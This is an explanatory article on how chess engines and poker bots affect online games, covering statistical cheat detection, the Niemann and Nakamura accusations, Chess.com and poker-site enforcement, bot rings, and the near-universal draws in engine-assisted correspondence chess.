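The full test replaces the average with a forecast for each position. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, explains that the model turns a rating into three numbers, for strategic judgment, tactical consistency and depth of thinking. From these it estimates how likely a player of that strength is to choose each legal move. If p is the estimated chance of matching the engine in a given position, then

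expected matches = Σp

standard deviation = √Σp(1 − p)

with the sums running over every position the player faced. Regan lowers the resulting z-scores by 10–15%, because decisions within one game aren't fully independent. The model also forecasts how much a player's errors should cost, measured in hundredths of a pawn.

The full test often clears the player. If her positions had more obvious moves than usual, so that a typical 2,100-rated player would have matched the engine 57 times, her 65 matches would give a z-score of only about 1.6.

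The method is weakest against someone who cheats rarely. Suppose an elite player normally matches the engine on 61% of moves. She secretly consults it on one move in ten, always in positions where she would have found the best move on her own half the time. She gains 5 matches per 100 moves, which gives a z-score of about 1. The score grows with the square root of the number of moves, so she would reach 4.5 only after about 1,900 moves, or nearly 80 games.

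### The base-rate problem

How strongly a z-score of 3 suggests cheating depends on how many people the site tests. Among a million honest accounts, about 1,350 will score above 3 by luck, and about 3 will score above 4.5.

An accused player needs to know what share of flagged accounts are innocent, which depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in in-person chess, and between one in 50 and one in 100 online. The table adds 100 cheats to the million honest players for in-person chess and 20,000 for online chess. It assumes that half of the cheats score above each threshold, which is generous at the higher ones.

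| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who are honest, in person | Share of flagged players who are honest, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| z above 3 | 1,350 | 96% | 12% |
| z above 4 | 32 | 39% | 0.3% |
| z above 4.5 | 3 | 6% | 0.03% |
| z above 5 | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.003% |

The same score can therefore justify a ban online but be far too low to justify one in a tournament hall. Regan wants a z-score of at least 5 before officials decide an in-person case on statistics alone. He accepts a lower score when there is other evidence. If officials find a phone on a player, he regards even 2.5 as telling, since very few honest players carry one. Websites can also record clicks, the timing of moves and switches to another window. If these data give an independent z-score of 3.5 and the moves also give 3.5, the combined score is 7/√2, or about 4.95.

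### Niemann, Nakamura and Naroditsky

The most famous cheating accusation in modern chess depended on the same question of prior odds. In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen of Norway, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

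Chess.com closed Niemann's account and withdrew his invitation to its Global Championship. That October, in a report known as the *Hans Report*, it argued that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money and as late as 2020. Chess.com said that neither Carlsen nor any other titled player had asked it to remove him, though it acknowledged that many top players had privately raised concerns.

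Niemann argued that nobody had shown any cheating in the game that started the affair. Chess.com's report found no direct evidence of in-person cheating, and neither did Regan. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, alleging defamation and collusion, and pointed out that Chess.com was buying Carlsen's company. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. Chess.com reinstated Niemann and stood by its report, while Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game.

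Past online cheating surely raises the odds above one in 10,000, but nobody knows by how much, and a single game has too few moves to settle the question. The scandal didn't hurt chess as a spectacle. Netflix released a film about it in April 2026, and Mezrich (2026) wrote a book about it, *Checkmate*.

A year after the Sinquefield Cup, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik cast suspicion on Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, who had scored 45.5 points in 46 online blitz games. Kramnik argued that such a streak was too improbable to be honest. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the streak given honest play with the chance of honest play given the streak. Nakamura plays an enormous number of games, mostly against weaker opponents, so he will have some remarkable streaks. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, estimated a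 99.6% probability that he had not cheated. They also criticised Nakamura's defence as cherry-picking. Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026).

Kramnik also accused Naroditsky, who denied it and said in his last livestream that people now assumed the worst whenever he played well. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, of an abnormal heartbeat that a toxicology report attributed to an accidental overdose. ABC News reported that FIDE, the international chess federation, suspended Kramnik in July 2026 for at least a year for making accusations without adequate evidence. Kramnik plans to appeal and says attempts to link him to the death have no factual basis.

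Secret engine use can harm even players who never face it. When good results invite suspicion, strong players who play honestly get less credit for them, much like honest top scorers on an online programming test.

### Closures, refunds and cameras

Chess.com closed about 152,000 accounts for cheating in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). The company's *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* reports that software makes 85% of closures without a human decision, on grounds such as inhuman strength. Nearly 40% of closed accounts are no more than two weeks old, and the median closed account has played 52 games.

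These figures give a rough estimate of how often an ordinary player meets a cheat. If each of the 152,000 accounts had played 52 games that month, they would have appeared in about 8 million games. That is about 1% of the games between people on Chess.com, which hosts around 23 million on a busy day, or some 700 million a month. Someone who plays five games a day would meet one or two such accounts a month. The estimate leaves out cheats who were never caught and undercounts some who played for a long time before they were, but it also includes many games that the closed accounts played honestly.

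Chess.com can compensate players who lost to cheaters by refunding their rating points, whereas a poker room would need money to compensate its players. In June 2026 Chess.com refunded 46.1 million points and closed 148,623 accounts, according to its monthly update, *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). That is about 310 points for each closed account, shared among its opponents.

The company has also considered pairing new accounts mainly with each other until they have played enough games without cheating. That would protect established players, but honest beginners would wait longer and face more cheaters. Bans would also be harder to evade if each person could open only one account, but that would require a way to verify who owns each account.

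The company reviews titled players (holders of official titles such as grandmaster) more carefully because they can honestly produce very strong games. Eight analysts handle their cases, and *Titled Review Process Explained* reports that the company closes an account only on a unanimous vote. Because of this caution, some cheaters remain on the site.

Online chess most resembles poker in its prize events, where a cheat takes money from other players. For its *Chess.com Fair Play Report*, Chess.com simulated hundreds of thousands of past games from Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize event, and counted how many players did better than chance would allow. It estimated that cheats were almost always under 2% of the field. Regan reproduced the findings of an earlier company report that compared upsets online and in person, and *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*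 records his broad agreement. But 2% of a field of 400 is eight people, which is enough for a cheat to take a prize.

Since September 2025, everyone in these events has had to use Proctor, an app that monitors the player through two cameras and a microphone, along with the desktop and running programs. Previously, Chess.com had watched only some of the players, over Zoom. The company reported in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* that the number of titled players' accounts closed for cheating in prize events had halved. Seven of the remaining closures came from events that didn't use Proctor. Six people were caught while using it, typically for impersonation or taking advice from someone nearby.

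Fewer closures could also mean that cheaters have found better ways to avoid detection, and the figures come from the company that makes the app. Still, the cheating that turned up was clumsy and visible, as one would expect if the cameras had made engines hard to use.

Chess.com's anti-cheating software, Proctor, intrudes on honest players' privacy and inconveniences them. Some complained of lag and trouble with virtual private networks. Grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani publicly objected after receiving zero points for rounds they missed in the 2026 Chess.com Open. Danny Rensch, the company's chief chess officer, replied that many problems blamed on Proctor came from players' own connections or devices. Chess.com still changed the rule, and now includes players who lose connection in the next round's pairings.

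### Do faster games and shuffled pieces help?

Shorter time limits make some kinds of cheating harder. In a three-minute game of 40 moves, a player has 4.5 seconds a move, and in a one-minute "bullet" game only 1.5, which is hardly enough to type a position into a phone. But a program that reads the board and moves the pieces by itself is not slowed at all, although its timing may give it away. Faster games also reduce the value of preparation, since a player has no time to find the best reply to a surprise and must rely on instinct. (Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, went the other way and mostly allows engines.)

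Chess960 deals with preparation more directly. The former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced it in 1996, and promoters now often call it Freestyle chess. It shuffles the pieces on the back row, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 for the queen and 10 for the knights, which leaves only one arrangement for the rooks and king, so there are 960 starting positions. A player who has memorised twenty moves of engine analysis for the usual position has almost no use for it in the other 959, and if the organisers draw the position just before play, nobody has time to prepare.

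Chess960 does nothing about cheating during the game, because Stockfish plays it too. It also solves a problem that mainly affects professionals, which may be why it remains less popular than standard chess. When Proctor became compulsory in September 2025, Titled Tuesday was drawing over 400 players a week and its Chess960 counterpart, Freestyle Friday, just over 100, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2025). Chess960 has more momentum at the elite level, where Carlsen and others played a Freestyle Grand Slam tour through 2025 and FIDE will hold a Freestyle World Championship in 2027.

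## What did bots and solvers do to online poker?

Online chess survived strong engines partly because cheaters took only rating points from their opponents, whereas cheaters at online poker take money. Strong poker programs also arrived later than strong chess engines, just as lawmakers and prosecutors were breaking up the online poker market, so it is hard to measure how much of the damage the programs caused.

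### Whose deposits pay for the game

Every dollar that professionals win or a poker room takes as rake was first deposited by a player. Recreational players' deposits are the ones that matter, because these players mostly don't take the money out again. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes the Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel, who wrote that without these hobbyists "the game's economy would collapse". In Bloomberg's podcast interview *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024), Chellel put the sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year and players' bets at $100 billion or more.

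A rake of three dollars in every hundred adds up because players bet the same dollar many times. In the six-player example earlier, the room ended up with three quarters of what the recreational players lost. The room can't take rake again from a dollar that a professional or a bot withdraws, so in the long run an operator has a reason to want its recreational players to lose slowly.

Those players are unlikely to notice a bot from their results, because luck hides its effect. In no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker, results have a standard deviation of roughly 90 big blinds per 100 hands. In the earlier example, a bot's arrival raised a recreational player's losses by 6.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Even if she knew exactly what she used to lose, for the change to stand out by two standard errors she would need 2 × 90/√n = 6.7, where n is the number of 100-hand blocks she has played.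 That works out to about 72,000 hands, or 960 hours at 75 hands an hour, and hardly any recreational player lasts that long. She leaves because her money ran out sooner than she'd hoped, or because she heard that the site was full of bots.

### How programs came to beat professionals

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the table, and players bet after each stage of the deal. Bet sizes are fixed in the limit version. In no-limit, a player can bet any amount up to her whole stack, so the game has vastly more possible situations.

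The research programs that mastered these games are all based on a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, starting more or less at random. At each decision, it calculates how much better or worse each option would have done than its current mix of options. The running total for an option is its regret, and in the next round the program chooses options in proportion to their positive regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

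Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta used 200 computers for more than two months to compute Cepheus, a strategy for two-player limit hold'em published in 2015. The group tested it by calculating how much a perfect opponent who knew the whole strategy could win from it, not by playing matches against people. That opponent would win about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Someone who used the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years would play about 60 million hands and still couldn't be confident of finishing ahead, because of luck.

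Bots took longer to catch up with professionals at no-limit poker. In 2015 a Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, finished more than $700,000 in chips behind four professionals over 80,000 hands. Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* reports that the result counted as a statistical tie. Claudico lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a large margin, so the tie reflects how noisy poker results are more than how well Claudico played.

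Its successor, Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played four specialist professionals for 20 days in January 2017 at a Pittsburgh casino. To remove much of the luck of the deal, the organisers gave two of the professionals the same cards that Libratus held against the other two. Overnight, the program worked out better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had been using to probe it. Patrickson reports in *AI Poker Bots* that it won $1,766,250 in chips.

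Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, moved to six-player tables. An equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against one opponent, but that guarantee doesn't hold against five, so only actual play could show whether the method worked. In the main trial, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time.

| Program | Game | Test | Opponents | Result, in big blinds per 100 hands |
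|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player limit | Calculation, no match | A theoretical perfect opponent | Loses at most about 0.1 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 120,000 hands | 4 professionals | Won by 14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 hands | 5 at a time, from a pool of 13 professionals | Won by 4.8, standard error 2.5 |

Card Player's claim that Pluribus "dominated" its opponents is too strong, since its winning margin was just under two standard errors from zero, even after a statistical technique removed much of the luck. The game also had no rake. With the rake of 5 big blinds per 100 hands from the earlier example, Pluribus would have roughly broken even. But its opponents were among the best players alive, and recreational players make far more mistakes that a program can profit from.

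Pluribus's low cost was the more worrying result for poker rooms. Libratus had needed a supercomputer, but Brown and Sandholm estimated that computing Pluribus's basic strategy cost about $144 in rented cloud time, and the program ran on two ordinary processors during play.

### What solvers teach

A solver applies the same kind of calculation to a single situation. The user enters the shared cards, the pot and stack sizes, the bet sizes to allow and the hands each player might hold, and the solver returns near-equilibrium play for both sides. Solvers that ran on a home computer went on sale around 2015.

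A solver's output is usually a set of frequencies. Suppose the pot is $100, all the cards are out, and a player bets $100. Her opponent must pay $100 for a chance at $200, so calling makes money if more than a third of her bets are bluffs and loses money if fewer are. In equilibrium, a third of her bets are bluffs. Her opponent should call half the time. A bluff risks $100 to win $100, so if he folds more than half the time, she can profit by bluffing with any hand. A full solution consists of thousands of such balances, one for each hand and each run of cards. No person can memorise it, so professionals study the patterns.

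According to Card Player, newer AI-based tools such as GTO Wizard AI, released in 2023, let players freely change the stack sizes and possible hands, which once took hours of computation. General-purpose chatbots looked much worse when researchers first tested them. On PokerBench, a set of 11,000 solved situations from early 2025, GPT-4 picked the solver's action only slightly more than half the time. Models have improved greatly since, and a model that can write and run code doesn't need to be good at poker, because it can run a solver.

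Newser quotes Chellel as saying of all this study that "machines have taught us to play better, more boring poker." The economic effect is probably worse than the boredom. Unlike the gains from studying with a chess engine, the gains from studying poker come out of other players' deposits, and recreational players are mostly not the ones who buy solvers and spend evenings with them. Professionals who have all studied the same solutions also win less from each other, which makes them more dependent on newcomers.

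### What the sites ban

Solver study is legal everywhere in online poker, but only away from the table. Patrickson distinguishes it from bots and from real-time assistance, which is advice from a program or chart during a hand. Some sites have also banned software that gives no advice.

| Tool | Who makes the decision | When | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver study | The player | Between sessions | Allowed |
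| Real-time assistance | The player, following a program or chart | During the hand | Banned |
| Bot | The program | During the hand | Banned |
| Tracking software, which records hands and displays statistics on opponents | The player | During the hand | Varies; GGPoker now bans it |
| Seat-selection software, which finds weak opponents to sit with | The player | Before the hand | Increasingly banned |

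The distinction between studying with a solver and using one during play is hard to enforce because the same program can be used for both. Makers of online solvers now log what customers look up so that investigators can later compare the queries with hands played at the time.

### Bot rings

People worried about poker bots before there were good ones. Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots* relays an early Wired report about a commercial bot and the fear of an "infestation". The most thorough account of what followed is *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation.

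A group of mathematics, physics and economics students in Siberia, who were already playing online for money, wrote a poker program they called "the brain" and first ran it with a few friends. In 2012 and 2013 they entered it in an international contest for poker programs, where it beat the entries from Carnegie Mellon and Alberta. A bot built to win money was therefore among the strongest poker programs about four years before Libratus made headlines. Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation* describes how the students then began to franchise the program. Partners used it to run their own bot farms and handed over a share of the winnings, and other players came to call the business Bot Farm Corporation. Later the group sold the program to anyone who would pay.

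Chellel began with a grudge match in which a professional who played as Feruell lost about $20,000 over a few hundred hands to a loudmouth he considered a weak player. Feruell suspected his opponent was a bot. A few hundred hands are too few to confirm this, for the reasons given above. The investigation is convincing because Chellel travelled to Armenia and met three of the founders, who described their business openly and argued that they had only played the game as they found it. They have since started Deeplay, a company that sells bots to poker sites.

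Outsiders rarely learn how much of the play on a poker site comes from bots, but in October 2026 they got an estimate for QQPK, a young site aimed mostly at Asian players and licensed in Anjouan in the Comoros. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) describes how an anonymous analyst collected 3.78 million tournament hands from the site over three months. These contained 24 million player-hands (one for each player in each hand), and the analyst attributed about 17.5 million of them to bots. If those bots were spread evenly, a human at a six-seat table would have had five human opponents about once in 700 hands.

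The analyst published 11,469 account names so that others could check the work, and ran the same filters on a similar number of PokerStars tournament hands without finding a match. This is good evidence that the filters don't flag ordinary players, but weaker evidence that PokerStars has no bots, because the filters were built to recognise QQPK's bots and might miss another ring's. QQPK didn't deny that it had bots. Three days before the analyst published, it banned 724 accounts, about 6% of the number on the list.

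The January 2026 case got more attention. A video of a house with more than 20 computers, all apparently playing on major poker sites, spread on social media after the poker player Martin Zamani posted about it. Card Player writes that the footage was a few years old and that the bots were sharing their hidden cards with one another, which is a larger advantage than good strategy. European Business Magazine reports that within hours one operator banned 98 linked accounts and returned $156,446 to the players they had beaten. The magazine presents this as proof that sites can act fast, but it doesn't name the operator, so nobody can check the figures against the site's own account. If the footage was years old, it is also unclear what those accounts had been doing since it was filmed.

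Poker sites detect bots much as chess sites detect cheats. Software looks for behaviour too regular to be human over thousands of hands, and for accounts that behave alike. Staff, often former professionals, then review what it flags. European Business Magazine mentions integrity teams of 60 people. But most of the famous cases began with players who compared notes. According to Poker Academy, one WPT Global customer reported more than 130 suspected bots over four months, and the site banned many of them. The site paid him a reward of about $3.85 per bot and did not refund his losses.

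Players also misidentify bots. After a forum user alleged that a bot farm had taken nearly $10 million on Americas Cardroom, the company's chief executive replied that it had reviewed 368 accounts and cleared more than half, according to the blog of Pokerrrr, a poker app.

### How much of the decline was the bots' doing?

Chellel's interviewer said that players were leaving "in droves", and analysts at Morgan Stanley had called bots an existential problem for poker a few years earlier. Neither statement includes a count of the players who left. Online poker also suffered several other serious setbacks in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of any decline bots caused.

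The online poker boom began in 2003, when Chris Moneymaker, a Tennessee accountant who had qualified online, won the main event of the World Series of Poker (WSOP). In October 2006 President George W. Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets. PartyPoker, then the largest room, left the United States at once, and its owner's shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed. On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against the founders of both companies and of a third, Absolute Poker. American players lost their main sites overnight, and Full Tilt turned out to owe customers around the world about $390 million, most of which it didn't have. The shutdown and the missing money probably damaged trust more than anything a bot could have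 done that year.

In Europe, Italy, France and Spain each made licensed sites restrict residents to a national pool, though France, Spain and Portugal began to share tables in 2018. Small pools leave tables empty, which drives players away. American states have the same problem. Eight have legalised online poker, most recently Maine, whose 1.4 million people are too few to support their own site (Card Player, 2026). Of the other seven, all but Connecticut belong to an agreement that lets them share players, and WSOP Online now runs a pool across four states, according to Thompson (2026), in *GGPoker holds no US supplier approval*.

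Public figures for worldwide online poker revenue are one-off estimates, such as Chellel's $3 billion. The biggest operators are private or report poker as part of a wider gambling total. The most useful public series come from regulators, and New Jersey's is among the longest. The state's licensed sites made about $29 million from poker in 2014, their first full year, and about $21 million in 2019. Revenue jumped to about $39 million in 2020, when casinos were shut, and has since settled at around $30 million.

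Over the same decade, the state's online casino revenue, from slots and table games, grew from under $100 million to more than $2.3 billion. Casino games don't require a second player or any skill, and they earn operators far more per customer, so operators focused their marketing on them. Bots improved throughout these years, so their improvement can't explain why poker revenue nearly doubled in 2020. Bots could explain the decline before 2020, but competition from casino games and sports betting could explain it equally well.

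In France, betting in cash games roughly halved between 2011 and 2015, while tournament entries grew. This is what we would expect if recreational players were leaving the format where they lose the most to skilled opponents. But skilled human professionals would produce the same pattern without any bots, and so would a growing preference for tournaments.

The share of the decline due to bots can't be identified from the public record. The 2006 law and the 2011 indictments caused sudden breaks on known dates, and national pools clearly hurt liquidity, but bots and solvers had gradual effects that left no such break. An operator could estimate this share much better with its own data. For instance, it could compare how long new depositors stayed depending on whether they had shared a table with a bot that was later banned. No operator has published that comparison.

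Backgammon is the closest thing to a control case for poker, and its history is discouraging. Strong programs were available to home users by the late 1990s, and GNU Backgammon, a free program of expert strength, followed soon after, so honest players who played for money were exposed to superhuman cheats about a decade earlier than in poker. Because backgammon has only two players, a cheat's whole profit also comes from one opponent. PartyPoker's owner opened a backgammon site in 2006, but backgammon for money never came close to poker's size. Easily available bots are an obvious possible cause, but backgammon was a small game to begin with, had no television audience or famous winner like Chris Moneymaker, and could have stayed small for many reasons. Online backgammon has lasted better as a pastime, with a program marking each player's errors after the match, much as on chess sites.

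### What the sites tried, and what became of it

**Refunds.** The simplest remedy is to confiscate a bot's balance and pay back its victims. Americas Cardroom adopted a formal policy in April 2019 after a customer vote and published the names of eight closed accounts and every refund, according to a company representative's forum post (ACR Rep (2019), *Important annoucnement from WPN*). 888poker returned $362,893 to 4,068 players in 2023, an average of about $89 each, and more than $1.2 million since 2021 (888poker, 2024).

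| Site | Accounts closed | Returned or promised | Per closed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 888poker, 2023 | 161 | $362,893 | $2,254 |
| Unnamed site, January 2026 | 98 | $156,446 | $1,596 |
| QQPK, October 2026 | 724 | $300,000 (promised) | $414 |

Refunds repair some trust, and an $89 refund is a pleasant surprise for someone who deposits $50 at a time. But refunds arrive late (after three months or more, according to WPT Global's representative) and go only to victims of detected bots, and many of those players have already quit.

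**Bans on tracking software.** Tracking programs record every hand a player sees and display statistics by her opponents' names, which helps regulars find and target weak players. Sites that wanted to protect recreational players had been turning against these tools for years. Card Player reports that CoinPoker, for the same reason, banned accounts that used seat-selection software.

GGPoker banned heads-up displays (HUDs) from 1 December 2026. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) attributes the ban to a "superuser" scandal in which attackers could see other players' hidden cards. The attackers used two compromised third-party programs, including the table-management tool Jurojin, and are known to have targeted about 30 high-stakes players (Sofen's *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement* (2026)). Losses may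 have reached $4 million, and Americas Cardroom refused refunds (Conneller's *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (2026)). GGPoker's software now scans for other poker programs, and players who ignore its warnings risk suspension (USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026)). The company also added a check for suspiciously high win rates.

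The ban fixes a real problem, but it also takes away records that outsiders have used to detect suspicious accounts. The QQPK analyst worked from hands that tracking software had collected, and so did the coach who reviewed 32,780 hands and flagged the player at the centre of the malware affair. Without such records, customers have to take the operator's word about bots. That is hard to do when QQPK, which had every hand on its own servers, banned 724 accounts and an outsider found about 12,000.

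Bodog removed player names from its tables in 2011, and other sites later let players change their names. This keeps professionals from recognising and hunting weak players, but it also keeps anyone outside the company from building up a record on a suspicious account. The change is probably worthwhile for recreational players on an honest, competent site. On a site like QQPK, it would have hidden nearly all of the evidence.

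In 2014 PokerStars introduced Spin & Go, a fast three-player tournament with a random prize, in which luck matters more than in a long game with deep stacks. Many sites copied it. Suppose three players each pay $10, the site keeps 7%, and the winner takes an average prize of $27.90. Three equal players each lose 70 cents a game. If one of them is a professional who wins 38% of the time, he makes about 60 cents a game and the other two each lose about $1.35. The professional nearly doubles their losses, but he would take more from them in a long game with deep stacks. They also each win 31% of the time, often enough to keep the game fun.

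Poker formats with shorter stacks and more luck were a response to human professionals, and they help less against bots. Shorter stacks leave fewer possible decisions, which makes the game easier to solve, and a bot can make up for a small edge by playing more tables.

The founders of Bot Farm Corporation told Chellel that they now want to build games that match players of similar ability and favour newcomers, like the lower leagues of a tennis club. Professionals would have no reason to join these games, which may be why the large rooms haven't built them.

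Licensed sites verify a customer's name, age and often location before paying out. These identity checks limit each person to one account and make bans harder to evade, but they don't show who or what is making the decisions once the account is open.

Having the players in the room is the surest check against bots and solvers. The World Series of Poker main event costs $10,000 to enter and allows one entry per person, so the number of entrants is a fair measure of how many people want to play enough to travel for it.

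| Year | Main event entries | Online poker at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 839 | Moneymaker qualifies online and wins |
| 2006 | 8,773 | US payments law follows in October |
| 2007 | 6,358 | PartyPoker has left the US |
| 2011 | 6,865 | Indictments in April |
| 2015 | 6,420 | Cepheus; solvers go on sale |
| 2019 | 8,569 | Pluribus |
| 2023 | 10,043 | |
| 2024 | 10,112 | Bloomberg's bot-farm investigation |
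| 2025 | 9,735 | |

Entries to the World Series of Poker (WSOP) Main Event fell by more than a quarter after the 2006 US law against online gambling payments, partly because online rooms had been sending thousands of qualifiers. They barely changed after the 2011 indictments of online poker operators, and reached their record after both solvers and bots had become common. People evidently still want to play poker against strangers, even those who have studied with solvers. Some of the growth may come from players who gave up on online poker, though nobody has counted them. GGPoker's owner bought the WSOP in 2024, which suggests that it thinks online and live poker help each other more than they compete.

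Live events have had to adapt too. During the final of the 2024 World Series of Poker (WSOP) main event, supporters of the eventual winner consulted a laptop beside the table. The 2025 rules banned electronic devices once a tournament reaches its last three tables. Card Player reported that GGPoker might also bar players it had banned online from WSOP events.

Smaller live tournaments also draw crowds. In 2025 the WSOP drew 3,338 players to a $1,000 event for people aged 60 and over. At a casino in Mississippi, a $500 tournament with random bounties for knocking out opponents drew 2,628 entries. An 88-year-old woman entered because someone had taken her favourite slot machine. She finished 14th in her first tournament and won $10,100.

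## What happens when machine help is openly allowed?

Poker rooms and chess sites work hard to keep programs out of games meant for people, but some contests and markets allow them. Participants then no longer have to guess which opponents are secretly using a program, which removes the adverse selection that drives honest players away from a poker site. But they may still have little influence on the result, and may still lose money to the best programs.

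### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, so a tournament can last two years or more. Players once sent their moves by post, but most now enter them on the server of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which allows players to use chess engines. A player can leave an engine running overnight on one position, search databases of millions of games, and look up perfect play in any ending with seven pieces or fewer.

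Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. He won one game because his opponent entered a move incorrectly, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, the other 120 games produced one ordinary decisive result, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) compares his score with that of Hans Berliner, who won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

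Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. His account of a draw with Sergey Osipov, probably the same game, shows how small the chances of winning have become. His plan required luring a black pawn forward three squares. The first step took 37 moves. He thought he could force the second, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

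*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reported that about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws by late 2025. In a final with 17 players, each plays 16 games. At that rate, each player has a 72% chance (0.98^16) of drawing every game, so about 12 of the 17 would finish without a win or a loss. Two or three of the 136 games would decide the title. In the 34th final, which began in December 2024, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws.

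Engines have made correspondence chess players almost equal, which has removed most of the uncertainty about results and most of the reward for effort.

### Changing what a draw is worth

Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, thinks the problem lies in how chess scores draws. *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* (Ratnaparkhi, 2024) sets out his system in full. A win scores 5:0. After a draw, the tournament director adds up each player's remaining pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The player with more material gets 3 points and the other gets 1. If the totals match, each gets 2. For example, a rook against a bishop and a pawn is 5 against 4, so the draw scores 3:1. If the bishop's side had a second pawn, the draw would score 2:2.

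This gives players something to fight for in a game that neither can win. But it also gives the stronger side a reason to stop trying to win. Suppose a player can settle for a draw with an extra pawn, worth 3 points, or give the pawn back for an attack that wins with probability w and otherwise leads to an equal draw. The attack is the better choice only if

5w + 2(1 − w) > 3

which means w must be above one third. Under ordinary scoring, any chance of winning would justify the attack, as long as it carried no risk of losing. One reader of Nickel's article predicted that sacrifices would disappear and draws would rise to nearly 100%.

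More draws wouldn't defeat Rutar's purpose, since a 3:1 draw still separates two players. The American grandmaster Sam Shankland expected the system to pick almost the same winners as ordinary scoring, but to break ties that ordinary scoring would leave. Surya Ganguly, an Indian grandmaster, worried that it would make the game harder for Black. Rutar accepts that it increases the advantage of moving first, and would regard a 2:2 draw as a success for Black.

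The two grandmasters tried the system in a fast eight-game online match in September 2024, which Ganguly won 26–11. ChessBase (2024) credits him with five wins, but the score and the number of games fit four wins, one loss and three equal draws. It also reports that none of the draws was a 3:1 draw, so the match didn't test the new part of the system. Both players were unaided, and unaided people playing fast make enough mistakes to produce decisive games under any scoring.

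A better test began on the ICCF server on 15 November 2025, with 13 strong correspondence players, 78 games and $2,000 in prize money from Rutar. Final standings do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and at the pace of the 34th final they could easily take another year.

The ICCF has also tried a new tie-break in some events, where it suspended the rule that a player needs more wins than losses to take a prize or title (ICCF, 2025). In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), a participant described a tournament that starts from deliberately unbalanced openings, as engine-against-engine contests do, and expected 99% of its games to be decisive. That would nearly eliminate draws, but if the opening decides who wins, the result reveals little about the players.

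### Have the players left?

The ICCF's recent figures on participation in correspondence chess are mixed, even though so few games are decisive. The table draws on *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), *Report of the Postal Tournament Office* (Tani, 2025) and *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026, Neuhardenberg* (Frerichs, 2026). In norm tournaments, players can earn results that count towards a title.

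| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Players starting the world championship preliminaries | about 180 (2025) | 221 (2026) |
| Players in new norm tournaments | 1,086 (2024) | 1,000 (2025) |
| Players in new postal tournaments | 44 (2023) | 33 (2024) |
| New titles a month | about 39 (previous 12 months) | about 60 (April 2025 to May 2026) |

Norm tournaments drew another 406 players in the first half of 2026, a slower pace than in 2025. The championship preliminaries grew, though, and Tani describes entries across the championship's stages as stable. Around a thousand people a year still enter these events, knowing that nearly every game will be a draw, far fewer than the millions who use Chess.com daily. The figures begin long after engines became dominant, so they can't show how many players left in the 2000s and 2010s.

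The game may be in more trouble at the highest level than at the lowest. The next world championship final won't start until 2027, and Tani could only hope that 17 qualified players would want to take part.

The rise in titles is odd in a game where hardly anyone wins, and Frerichs gives no cause. The draws may explain it, because a title norm requires a certain score against opponents of a given strength, and anyone with a good engine can now expect about half the points against anybody. If so, the titles now mean less than they did.

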